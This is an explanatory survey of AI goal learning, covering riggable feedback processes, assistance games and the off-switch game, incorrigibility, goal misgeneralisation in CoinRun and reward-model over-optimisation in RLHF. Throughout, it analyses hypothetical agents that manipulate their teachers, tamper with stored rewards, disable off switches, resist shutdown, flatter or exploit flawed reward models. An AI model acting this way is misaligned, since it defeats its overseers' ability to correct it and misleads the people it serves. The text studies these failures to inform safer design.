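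In their numerical example, an agent can gather rocks or diamonds. An expert has truthfully told it that the user wants diamonds, and it has two actions left. Gathering a rock always works, but looking for a diamond works only a quarter of the time. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it gathers what the latest feedback asked for. If it looks for diamonds twice, its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An ordinary agent instead visits a fool, who always says "rock", and then gathers a rock for a reward of 1.

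Everitt and Hutter describe three designs that give the fool plan a value of 0:

- The agent judges its plans only by the feedback it already has, and ignores the fact that later feedback will change its goal. This resembles Witsenhausen's assumed permanence.
- The agent uses the feedback it would have received under a safe policy that never visits the fool.
- The agent tries to satisfy the user's real preferences, and treats feedback only as evidence about them. It knows that the fool says "rock" whatever the user wants, so it learns nothing from him.

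The third design depends on the agent knowing how reliable each source is. Suppose it wrongly believes that the expert and the fool are each right 90% of the time. After hearing from the expert, it is 90% sure that the user wants diamonds, so looking for them is worth 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 per step. It thinks a second opinion would raise this to about 0.29 per step on average, which makes visiting the fool worthwhile if it has at least five actions left. The fool says "rock", so the agent's probability that the user wants diamonds falls to 0.5, and it starts gathering rocks because they are easier to find.

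This agent wasn't trying to change its goal, because it believed the fool would probably say "diamond". Its learning process is uninfluenceable according to its beliefs, but visiting the fool still reliably pushes it towards rocks. Experience may not correct the mistake, since the agent never observes the user's real preferences and so can't check how often each source is right. The designers have to supply that information.

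The counterfactual design avoids some of this difficulty, because the agent can accept feedback as given if the safe policy stays away from the fool. However, the designers must know a safe policy, and the agent must be able to predict what would have happened under it. Everitt and Hutter suggest training the safe policy to a modest level of skill in a simulation. For systems that answer questions, they cite Armstrong's idea of choosing at random whether anyone reads an answer, since an unread answer can't influence anyone.

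Counterfactual learning may also make the agent ignore good advice. Suppose the child's mother says "doctor", then changes her answer to "banker" after seeing the child faint at the sight of blood. If the default policy was only to go and ask her, she would not have seen the child faint under that policy, and her answer would still be "doctor". A child who learns counterfactually would therefore keep trying to become a doctor.

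Even an agent that wants only better information may use bad methods to get it. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user about what they want.

### What the agent learns

An uninfluenceable process can still lead the agent to the wrong goal. The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning* describes two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An agent wants to know which of two goals people prefer. If it must immediately ask a randomly chosen guard and accept his answer, it can't manipulate the result, but it will pursue the wrong goal half the time.

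The agent can manipulate even a more careful procedure, in which it first finds out which guard is truthful and accepts an answer only when it is sure. It can do this because it controls when it has to accept an answer. Suppose it is almost sure that the red guard is truthful, and expects him to name the goal that is harder to achieve. It can then stop investigating before it becomes sure, or force him to name the easier goal.

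A reader of the post made a stronger objection. Suppose the reward function measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and the learning process gives this function a probability of 1 whatever happens. The agent can't influence which function it learns, but it has a reason to drug the teacher so that they smile. Any fixed reward function passes the test, however bad it is. The reader concluded that the definition needs further constraints, and that designers should first try to limit what the agent can actually do to the teacher. An agent that can influence its teacher but assumes it can't has false beliefs about its environment.

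The objection is correct, but it is about a different failure. Armstrong and colleagues are trying to stop an agent from choosing its own goal, and an agent that doesn't do this can still pursue a bad goal that its designers gave it.

It can also be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it is rigging anything. The post *reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of a medical AI that knows an operation would help a patient but may not operate without consent. Its designers could give it a fixed reward function that scores the result of the operation if the patient consents, and the result of doing nothing if he refuses. The AI would then try to persuade him. The child who chooses the parent likely to say "banker" maximises a function of the same form, in which a person's answer decides which score counts. We want doctors to persuade patients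 in some ways and not in others, so the designers would still have to specify what counts as genuine consent.

### Changing the learning process later

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Whether people step in depends partly on what they see the agent do, so the agent can behave in ways that encourage or prevent a change. To avoid this, the designers must settle a great deal in advance. Even the child's simple rule requires definitions of "parent" and "asking" that settle, for example, whether a forged letter from the mother counts as her answer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

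Everitt and Hutter propose one way to keep the learning process open to correction. The agent could learn in an uninfluenceable way but plan as if nobody will ever change how it learns. Like Armstrong's indifferent agent, it would then have no reason to resist such a change, but it would also have no reason to preserve people's ability to make one.

Recent work still recommends learning during operation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a reward function specified before the agent knows its environment is clearly not the best option. It suggests that the designer could comment on the agent's actions, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This would help correct mistakes that a fixed reward function would make permanent. But an agent that chooses which questions to ask, and what its designer gets to see, is much like the child choosing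 between its parents.

Separating the agent from its source of reward may also be hard in practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment. But the computer that stores a general-purpose AI's rewards is part of its environment, so the AI might tamper with it, much as Dewey's cleaning robot might take the button.

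An agent can also influence a learning process without trying to raise its reward. Developers train many language models on people's comparisons of answers that the models wrote. Suppose a model's best-written answers also recommend a particular brand. People choose those answers for the writing, and the reward model may learn to favour the brand. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training from human feedback can reinforce unwanted behaviour such as brand promotion or political propaganda. The paper distinguishes this from reward tampering, where the aim is a higher reward, and finds that alignment tampering requires neither poisoned data nor a model that knows it is in training. Such a process can still be riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, which requires only that the expected result depend on how the agent behaves.

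## A robot unsure what its owner wants

The child had no right career until a parent named one, but a household robot is in a better position if its owner already knows what she wants, because it only has to find out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. The owner and the robot act in the same environment and get the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what she wants. She knows θ, but the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values. Because θ is constant and the robot can't affect it, the learning is uninfluenceable.

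A robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should learn to make her coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Its goal is always to satisfy her, and only its estimate of how to do so changes, so it has no old goal to defend if she turns out to prefer bread. Armstrong's baking agent, in contrast, had a goal of its own, so its designers had to compensate it when they changed that goal from cakes to bread.

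The owner also has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. Suppose she values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Her θ is 0.52, but the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips. The robot would infer that θ is above a half, 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is close to a half and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less to her, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

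### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and she knows which. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and switching off is worth 0. Letting her decide is worth 0.6, because she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's result about free evidence.

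If the person errs at rate e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

Deferring beats acting only while the owner's error rate, e, is below 0.4, which is the robot's own probability of being wrong if it acts. Once the robot is certain the action is good, acting is worth 1 and deferring is worth 1 − e, so deferring gains nothing even if the owner never errs. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let him switch it off.

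People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming that the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, she is wrong 27% of the time about actions worth 1 or −1, but only 5% of the time about actions worth 3 or −3. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

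Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Suppose it can propose one of ten plans. One has a 60% chance of being good, and the others have a 10% chance each. The person stops bad plans, so a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0. Proposing the most promising plan is then worth 0.6 on average. A robot that thought all ten equally promising would choose at random, which is worth 0.15 on average.

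The robot may also know something the person doesn't. If it has inspected a bridge and she has seen only an old warning sign, she may rationally stop it from crossing even though the bridge is safe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less.

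### When the robot has finished learning

In these games, the robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.5 in the example above. If the robot could instead disable the switch and study her until it was certain, at a loss of 0.05, it would get 0.55 and afterwards have no reason to listen to her. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

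Defenders of assistance games reply that a robot which knows what people want doesn't need correction. This is a good reply if the robot has learned correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It has a reason to ask about colours, but an order to stop making paperclips wouldn't address anything it was unsure of.

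### Wrong priors and wrong models of the person

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's reason to defer. His robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers wrote a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot thinks the risky option is worth 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky option whatever the person orders, because it learns only about θ from her orders and prefers the risky option for either value of θ.

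The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the person would do better without the robot. Giving her a chance to order a shutdown before the loss happens doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. The theorem about deferring doesn't apply because it requires the robot's probabilities to be correct.

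If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe option and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. This gives her an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations where the button works. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no reason to remove the module.

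Testing the robot's model may not reveal the error. In one proposal, the robot obeys every order for a trial period, and keeps obeying if its model hasn't predicted those orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and represents both as "a". It correctly predicts that the person will always order "a", passes the test, and then does the bad action every time.

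Repeated orders may correct a robot that is overconfident but not certain. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is good and thinks its owner errs 5% of the time. If she tells it to stop, its confidence falls only to 84%, so it concludes that she is probably mistaken. A second order would lower its confidence to 22%, if it treats her errors as independent. But if the robot had started at 100%, no number of orders would change its mind, because it would have ruled out the possibility that the action was bad.

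A robot with a wrong model of its owner can also rule out the true value of θ. An owner who is teaching makes two paperclips only if her θ is above about 0.55. If an owner whose θ is 0.52 makes two paperclips when she isn't teaching, a robot that assumes she is teaching will wrongly conclude that her θ is above 0.55.

The robot's own choices can make this worse. Suppose it can serve dinner at six or eight, and assumes that its owner likes one of these times and dislikes the other. It expects her to finish her plate 80% of the time at the hour she likes and 40% of the time at the other. In fact she finishes it 70% of the time at six and 90% at eight. If the robot serves ten dinners at six and she finishes seven, the evidence favours "she likes six" by almost five to one. So it keeps serving dinner at six and becomes more certain that she likes six, although she prefers eight. *Dynamic Decision-Making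 under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls this pattern self-confirming. Had the robot started at eight, it would probably have settled on eight, so the belief it ends up with depends on chance.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI that can either flatter people or be honest. In its model of a misspecified learner, flattery can persist even if honesty earns more reward, for example when honesty is rewarded 90% of the time and flattery 60%. To rule out flattery, honesty has to be rewarded more than half the time and flattery less than half.

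A learner can also mistake a means for an end. Suppose a person waits outside a shop, with a one in ten chance each minute of getting to the counter. Waiting is worth 0 to her, a minute at the counter is worth −1, and the next minute, when she gets what she came for, is worth 10. She then goes back outside to wait, and averages 0.75 per minute overall. A learner might see that she values being at the counter, treat this as the reward, and stay there forever at −1 per minute. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that reward learning can fail this badly in an example of the same form.

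Even a prior that starts out broad enough may later become too narrow. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent able to modify itself might discard concepts that don't improve its performance, such as consent. The agent would then see people's corrections about consent as noise.

The assistance game in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier work. A longer list is less likely to omit what a person wants, but in the formal game her goal is always on the list. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allow for people who make mistakes or can't compare some options. Both still assume that the person and the robot share a prior, which is unlikely in practice, according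 to the signalling paper.

### A stated reward as evidence

People can also tell a robot what they want by writing a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat that function as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume only that the function leads to good behaviour in the setting she had in mind.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She gives the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and doesn't think of lava. If she really wants w*, the probability that she writes down the reward function w̃ is proportional to

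exp(β × the value, according to w*, of what w̃ makes the robot do in training)

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. There was no lava in training, so a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that rewards it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from what Alice wrote.

A robot that is unsure about lava may still cross it. Suppose it thinks crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and the shorter trip is worth another 0.5. On average the shortcut is worth 0.5, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst case instead, which is −9.5, so it goes around. In simulations, their robots entered lava much less often than robots that took the stated reward literally, even with no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings for each square.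 They did worse when the stated reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. If it could ask Alice about the lava, it would cross in two of the three cases, for an average of (0 + 0.5 + 10.5)/3 = 3.67. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be important.

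Their method still needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Suppose the robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of the three. Probably no such sum scores dirt, grass and lava as Alice would, and asking her more questions wouldn't add one to the prior.

### What behaviour can reveal

Behaviour can be ambiguous even when a person is perfectly rational. Someone laying a first brick could be building a wall or a tower. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that if the same action is best for two goals, the robot can't become certain which goal the person has by watching them take that action.

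Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers a robot that doesn't know how rational its owner is. The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner. For example, a man who drinks tea every morning may like tea and choose what he likes, hate tea and choose what he hates, or have no preferences and act from habit. If these explanations also agree about everything else he would do, the robot can't tell which is right by watching him for longer.

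Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The explanation that the man hates tea and chooses what he hates is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than some empty ones, because it has to specify his biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what he will pay for chocolate. This part of their argument is informal.

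A robot that accepted the explanation with two minus signs would treat an order to stop as proof that its action was good. Designers can rule this out only by adding assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The researchers hope a few would be enough for a robot to learn the rest from data.

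In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) start with the usual assumptions that people choose the best action or at least tend towards better ones. They find that the remaining ambiguity about the reward function does no harm while the robot uses the function it learned in the environment where it learned it. But the function is not guaranteed to work in a new environment, or if the robot is even slightly wrong about how the person discounts the future.

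Suppose the robot assumes that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. It can then add a reward of 900 for entering the kitchen and −1,000 for leaving one step later without changing the behaviour it predicts, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If the correct factor is 0.91, the same two rewards are together worth −10, and every short visit to the kitchen looks like a serious loss. The added rewards can be as large as we like, so even a tiny error in the factor can matter.

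These are worst cases, and a robot that considered such large hidden rewards unlikely would avoid this one. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and co-authors in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. One known flaw of the standard models is their constant discount rate. When a hyperbolic discounter abandons his plan, no constant rate fits both the plan and the later choice, so a robot using a standard model would have to treat one of them as a mistake or conclude that what he wants has changed.

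## Agents that take their goals from training examples

Unlike the household robot, most trained AI systems have no list of things their owner might want with a probability for each. Developers reward a neural network for good behaviour, and a training program adjusts its internal numbers so that the network repeats whatever earned reward. The network may come to pursue a goal, but the rewards it received may fit more than one.

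### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

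The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested one in the game *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better just because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

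The reward function in CoinRun was correct, because it rewarded only the coin. But in every training level, an agent whose goal was the coin would have made the same moves and earned the same reward of 10 as an agent whose goal was to reach the end. The rewards fitted both goals equally well, just as the ratings in Soares's example fitted both happy people and animatronic figures. Something other than the reward therefore had to determine which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn whichever goal is easier, and "go right" means the same thing in every level, whereas the agent has to find the coin on the screen.

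Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if its designers wanted it to seek lines and correct if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and both goals would have earned the same rewards in training.

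A goal that only roughly matches the reward can also go wrong. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers provided two keys for every chest instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

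### How many unusual levels are enough

Goal misgeneralisation became much less common in CoinRun when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. If an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin 55% of the time, it misses the coin in 45% of those levels, or 0.9% of all levels. At 10 reward per coin, it loses an average of 0.09 reward per level. The loss is small, but it means that training consistently penalises ignoring the coin. Varying the coin's position within part of the level can also be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found them anywhere in the level.

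Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study when training includes too few unusual levels to rule out the wrong goal. Their agent is a mouse that should look for cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is in the corner in all but 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may stop with this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of later levels, the mouse can lose an average of 0.9 per level. The researchers prove that ordinary training allows the wrong goal whenever the share of unusual levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. They don't claim that it will produce the wrong goal, and in CoinRun, making 2% of levels unusual was enough to prevent most of the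 failures.

To prevent goal misgeneralisation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having a second program choose the training levels. It looks for levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the reward it earned and the most it could have earned. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a regret of 1 when it isn't, so the program soon gives it mostly levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers prove that an agent which keeps its worst regret close to the minimum can't have the wrong goal in any kind of level the program can generate. In their experiments, existing versions of this method resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training did, but not always. The method also needs a reward function that is correct in the unusual levels, which is hard to guarantee for situations the designers haven't thought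 of.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues instead let their agent explore new CoinRun levels without any reward. From what it saw, it worked out two reward functions that both fitted its training, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person then chose between two pictures, each typical of success under one of the functions. After that answer and more practice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two functions without asking. The agent asked only one question in CoinRun, though Soares worried that an agent like this would have countless questions to ask.

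### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train large AI models in several stages, each with its own objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) study how this affects small agents in mazes. They rewarded each agent for reaching one object, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents again with a second object. Afterwards, they tested each of 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects by putting each pair in mazes and recording which object the agent reached first.

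The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in their training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score, assuming that an agent is more likely to choose the higher-scoring object. Scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted which object would be chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent that chose the yellow gem had gone by colour, so it is hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will follow.

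Preferences learned in the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. They could also prevent new preferences from forming. Suppose an agent is trained to reach a red cross and then a black cross. It already heads for crosses, so it can earn the new reward without learning much about black. Reversing the order of two stages could change the agent's final preferences a lot. We therefore need to know such an agent's whole training history, not just its latest reward function, to predict what it will pursue.

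### Does training install a utility function?

Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* distinguishes what a system was selected for from what it pursues. Evolution selected people for replication, but if they wanted replication itself, many more of them would donate sperm or eggs. A bottle cap pursues nothing, however carefully its designers optimised it. So we can't tell whether a network has a goal, or what that goal is, just from knowing that training selected it for high reward.

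Mikulik wrote the essay to introduce a longer 2019 report with Evan Hubinger and other co-authors. They were concerned that training might produce a network that searches for plans to achieve some objective. They called this mesa-optimisation. Such a network would have something like an inner utility function, which could differ from the reward function. If it was capable enough, it would have the reasons Omohundro gave for protecting that utility function from further training. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The CoinRun agent may only have a habit of moving right.

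Other researchers have argued since 2022 that reward is better understood as a signal that strengthens habits than as a statement of a goal. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner presses a button to reward it whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The reward strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as spotting rubbish and picking it up. It never strengthens reaching for the button, so the robot could understand what the button does and still have no desire to press it, whereas Dewey expected such a robot to take the button. The robot might even refuse to press it, because it could foresee that doing so would make it care about buttons instead of rubbish. On this view, training may leave an agent with many habits that depend on the situation, and a single utility function might not describe them all.

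This argument is weaker if the robot hits the button by accident early in training, since the reward would then strengthen that behaviour too. It is also weaker for language models, which are trained on much text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already reasons about earning reward while it works on a task, training could strengthen that reasoning.

Both sides agree that an agent doesn't automatically want its reward, but they disagree about whether it will have one goal of its own or a collection of habits. The CoinRun agent gives some support to the second possibility, because it is hard to find one utility function that describes both of its parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues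 let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

Brown and Young's results support the first possibility, because a single list of scores predicted most of their agents' choices. However, habits can also produce consistent choices. An agent that turns towards the most cross-like thing it can see will reliably choose crosses over rings without comparing possible futures. The scores help predict which object it will reach, but they don't show whether it would make plans to protect its preferences. Its early preferences could survive later training simply because nothing in it removed them.

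### From comparisons to a score

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward function. For tasks such as giving helpful advice, nobody can write the correct reward function down, so developers train a second network to predict which answers people would prefer. This network is the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the procedure (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

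1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person says which is better. Developers collect many such comparisons.
2. The reward model learns to give each answer a score that fits the comparisons.
3. The language model trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

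P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1. It therefore assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.38 to the person preferring A, but the person does prefer A. Training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the error, 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If we change each score by the full error, A's score becomes 1.12, B's becomes 0.38, and the probability rises to 0.68. In practice, training changes the network that computes the scores, so the scores of similar answers change too. This lets the reward model score answers that nobody has compared.

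Adding 100 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so the zero point is as arbitrary as it was for the traveller's holidays. But the formula fixes the unit, because it treats consistent choices as a sign of a strong preference. If people prefer A 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's. If they prefer it 99% of the time, its score is 4.6 higher. In the second case, A might be much better, or it might be slightly better in a way everyone notices, such as having one fewer spelling mistake.

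In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model:

score − λ × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

If λ is 0.1 and training raises an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.2, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which researchers use to measure how far training has moved the model.

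### When the score rises and the answers get worse

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reasonable reward model can lead to bad answers. In the example, a language model can give three answers to a request. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. The third answer is rare and has a lot of this feature.

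| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly ranks the good answer above the fair one, and these make up 98% of what it sees. Now suppose the language model writes several answers to each request and we keep the one with the highest score:

| Answers written | Average score | Average true quality |
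|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

When there are only a few answers to choose from, picking the one with the highest score mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. With more answers, at least one is likely to be a trick answer, which always scores highest despite being worse. The score then keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

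*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this pattern with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements, and language models trained on their scores. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning was roughly

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on things like the size of the small reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, and is back to zero when d reaches 12.2. A KL penalty let the language model earn a higher score at a given distance but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Larger language models over-optimised about as much as smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly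 on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

True quality doesn't always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing by its score does no harm. The harm comes from errors that favour certain kinds of answer, which training then makes more common.

Developers therefore need to know how far they can trust a reward model that learned from a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement can't exceed

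σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a request. If p is 0.01 and σ is 1, ten thousand comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.3, and a KL divergence above about 5.3 doesn't raise this limit. A million comparisons raise it only to 4.5. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, improvement did grow roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M.

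Over-optimisation can start very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studies a model trained on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training score rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger test of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee that a model is still answering well.

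### Why a small training error is not enough

Developers can't reliably prevent all this by giving the reward model a low average error on its training data, because the model could still be badly wrong about a rare answer. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and one terrible answer, with a true quality of 0, makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples. If the reward model scores that answer at 2 and scores everything else perfectly, its average error is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002. A language model that maximises the score will give the terrible answer every time. The same can happen at any average error above zero if the bad answer is rare enough.

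If every possible answer is common enough in the training data, a small average error guarantees that the highest-scoring answer is close to the best one. Suppose each answer makes up at least a tenth of the data and the average error is 0.001. Then no score can be wrong by more than 0.01, so the highest-scoring answer is at most 0.02 worse than the best. But a language model can write so many different paragraphs that almost all of them have a tiny probability, so the same guarantee would require an impossibly small average error.

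*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a more general bound on the reward model's error after training. The bound depends on the error on the original data and on an amplification factor, which grows as the language model's answers move away from that data. In the example, training makes the terrible answer 10,000 times as common, so the average error grows from 0.0002 to 2.

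A limit on KL divergence helps less than we might expect, because it restricts an average. Suppose the language model comes to give the terrible answer one time in ten, which is 1,000 times as often as before, and otherwise answers as it did. The KL divergence is still only about 0.6. These are worst cases, since a real reward model may score the terrible answer correctly, but the developers can't tell whether it does from low error on the training data.

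### Retraining the reward model

Developers can correct such errors by collecting new comparisons of the language model's current answers. If the terrible answer has become common, people will see and reject it, and the next reward model will learn to give it a low score.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this on a small language model, with a larger gold model in place of people. After one round, the gold model's score fell below zero when training moved the language model too far. After four rounds, with the language model starting afresh each time, the score stayed positive even when training moved the language model a long way. Keeping all the old comparisons and adding the new ones worked best. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method they tried.

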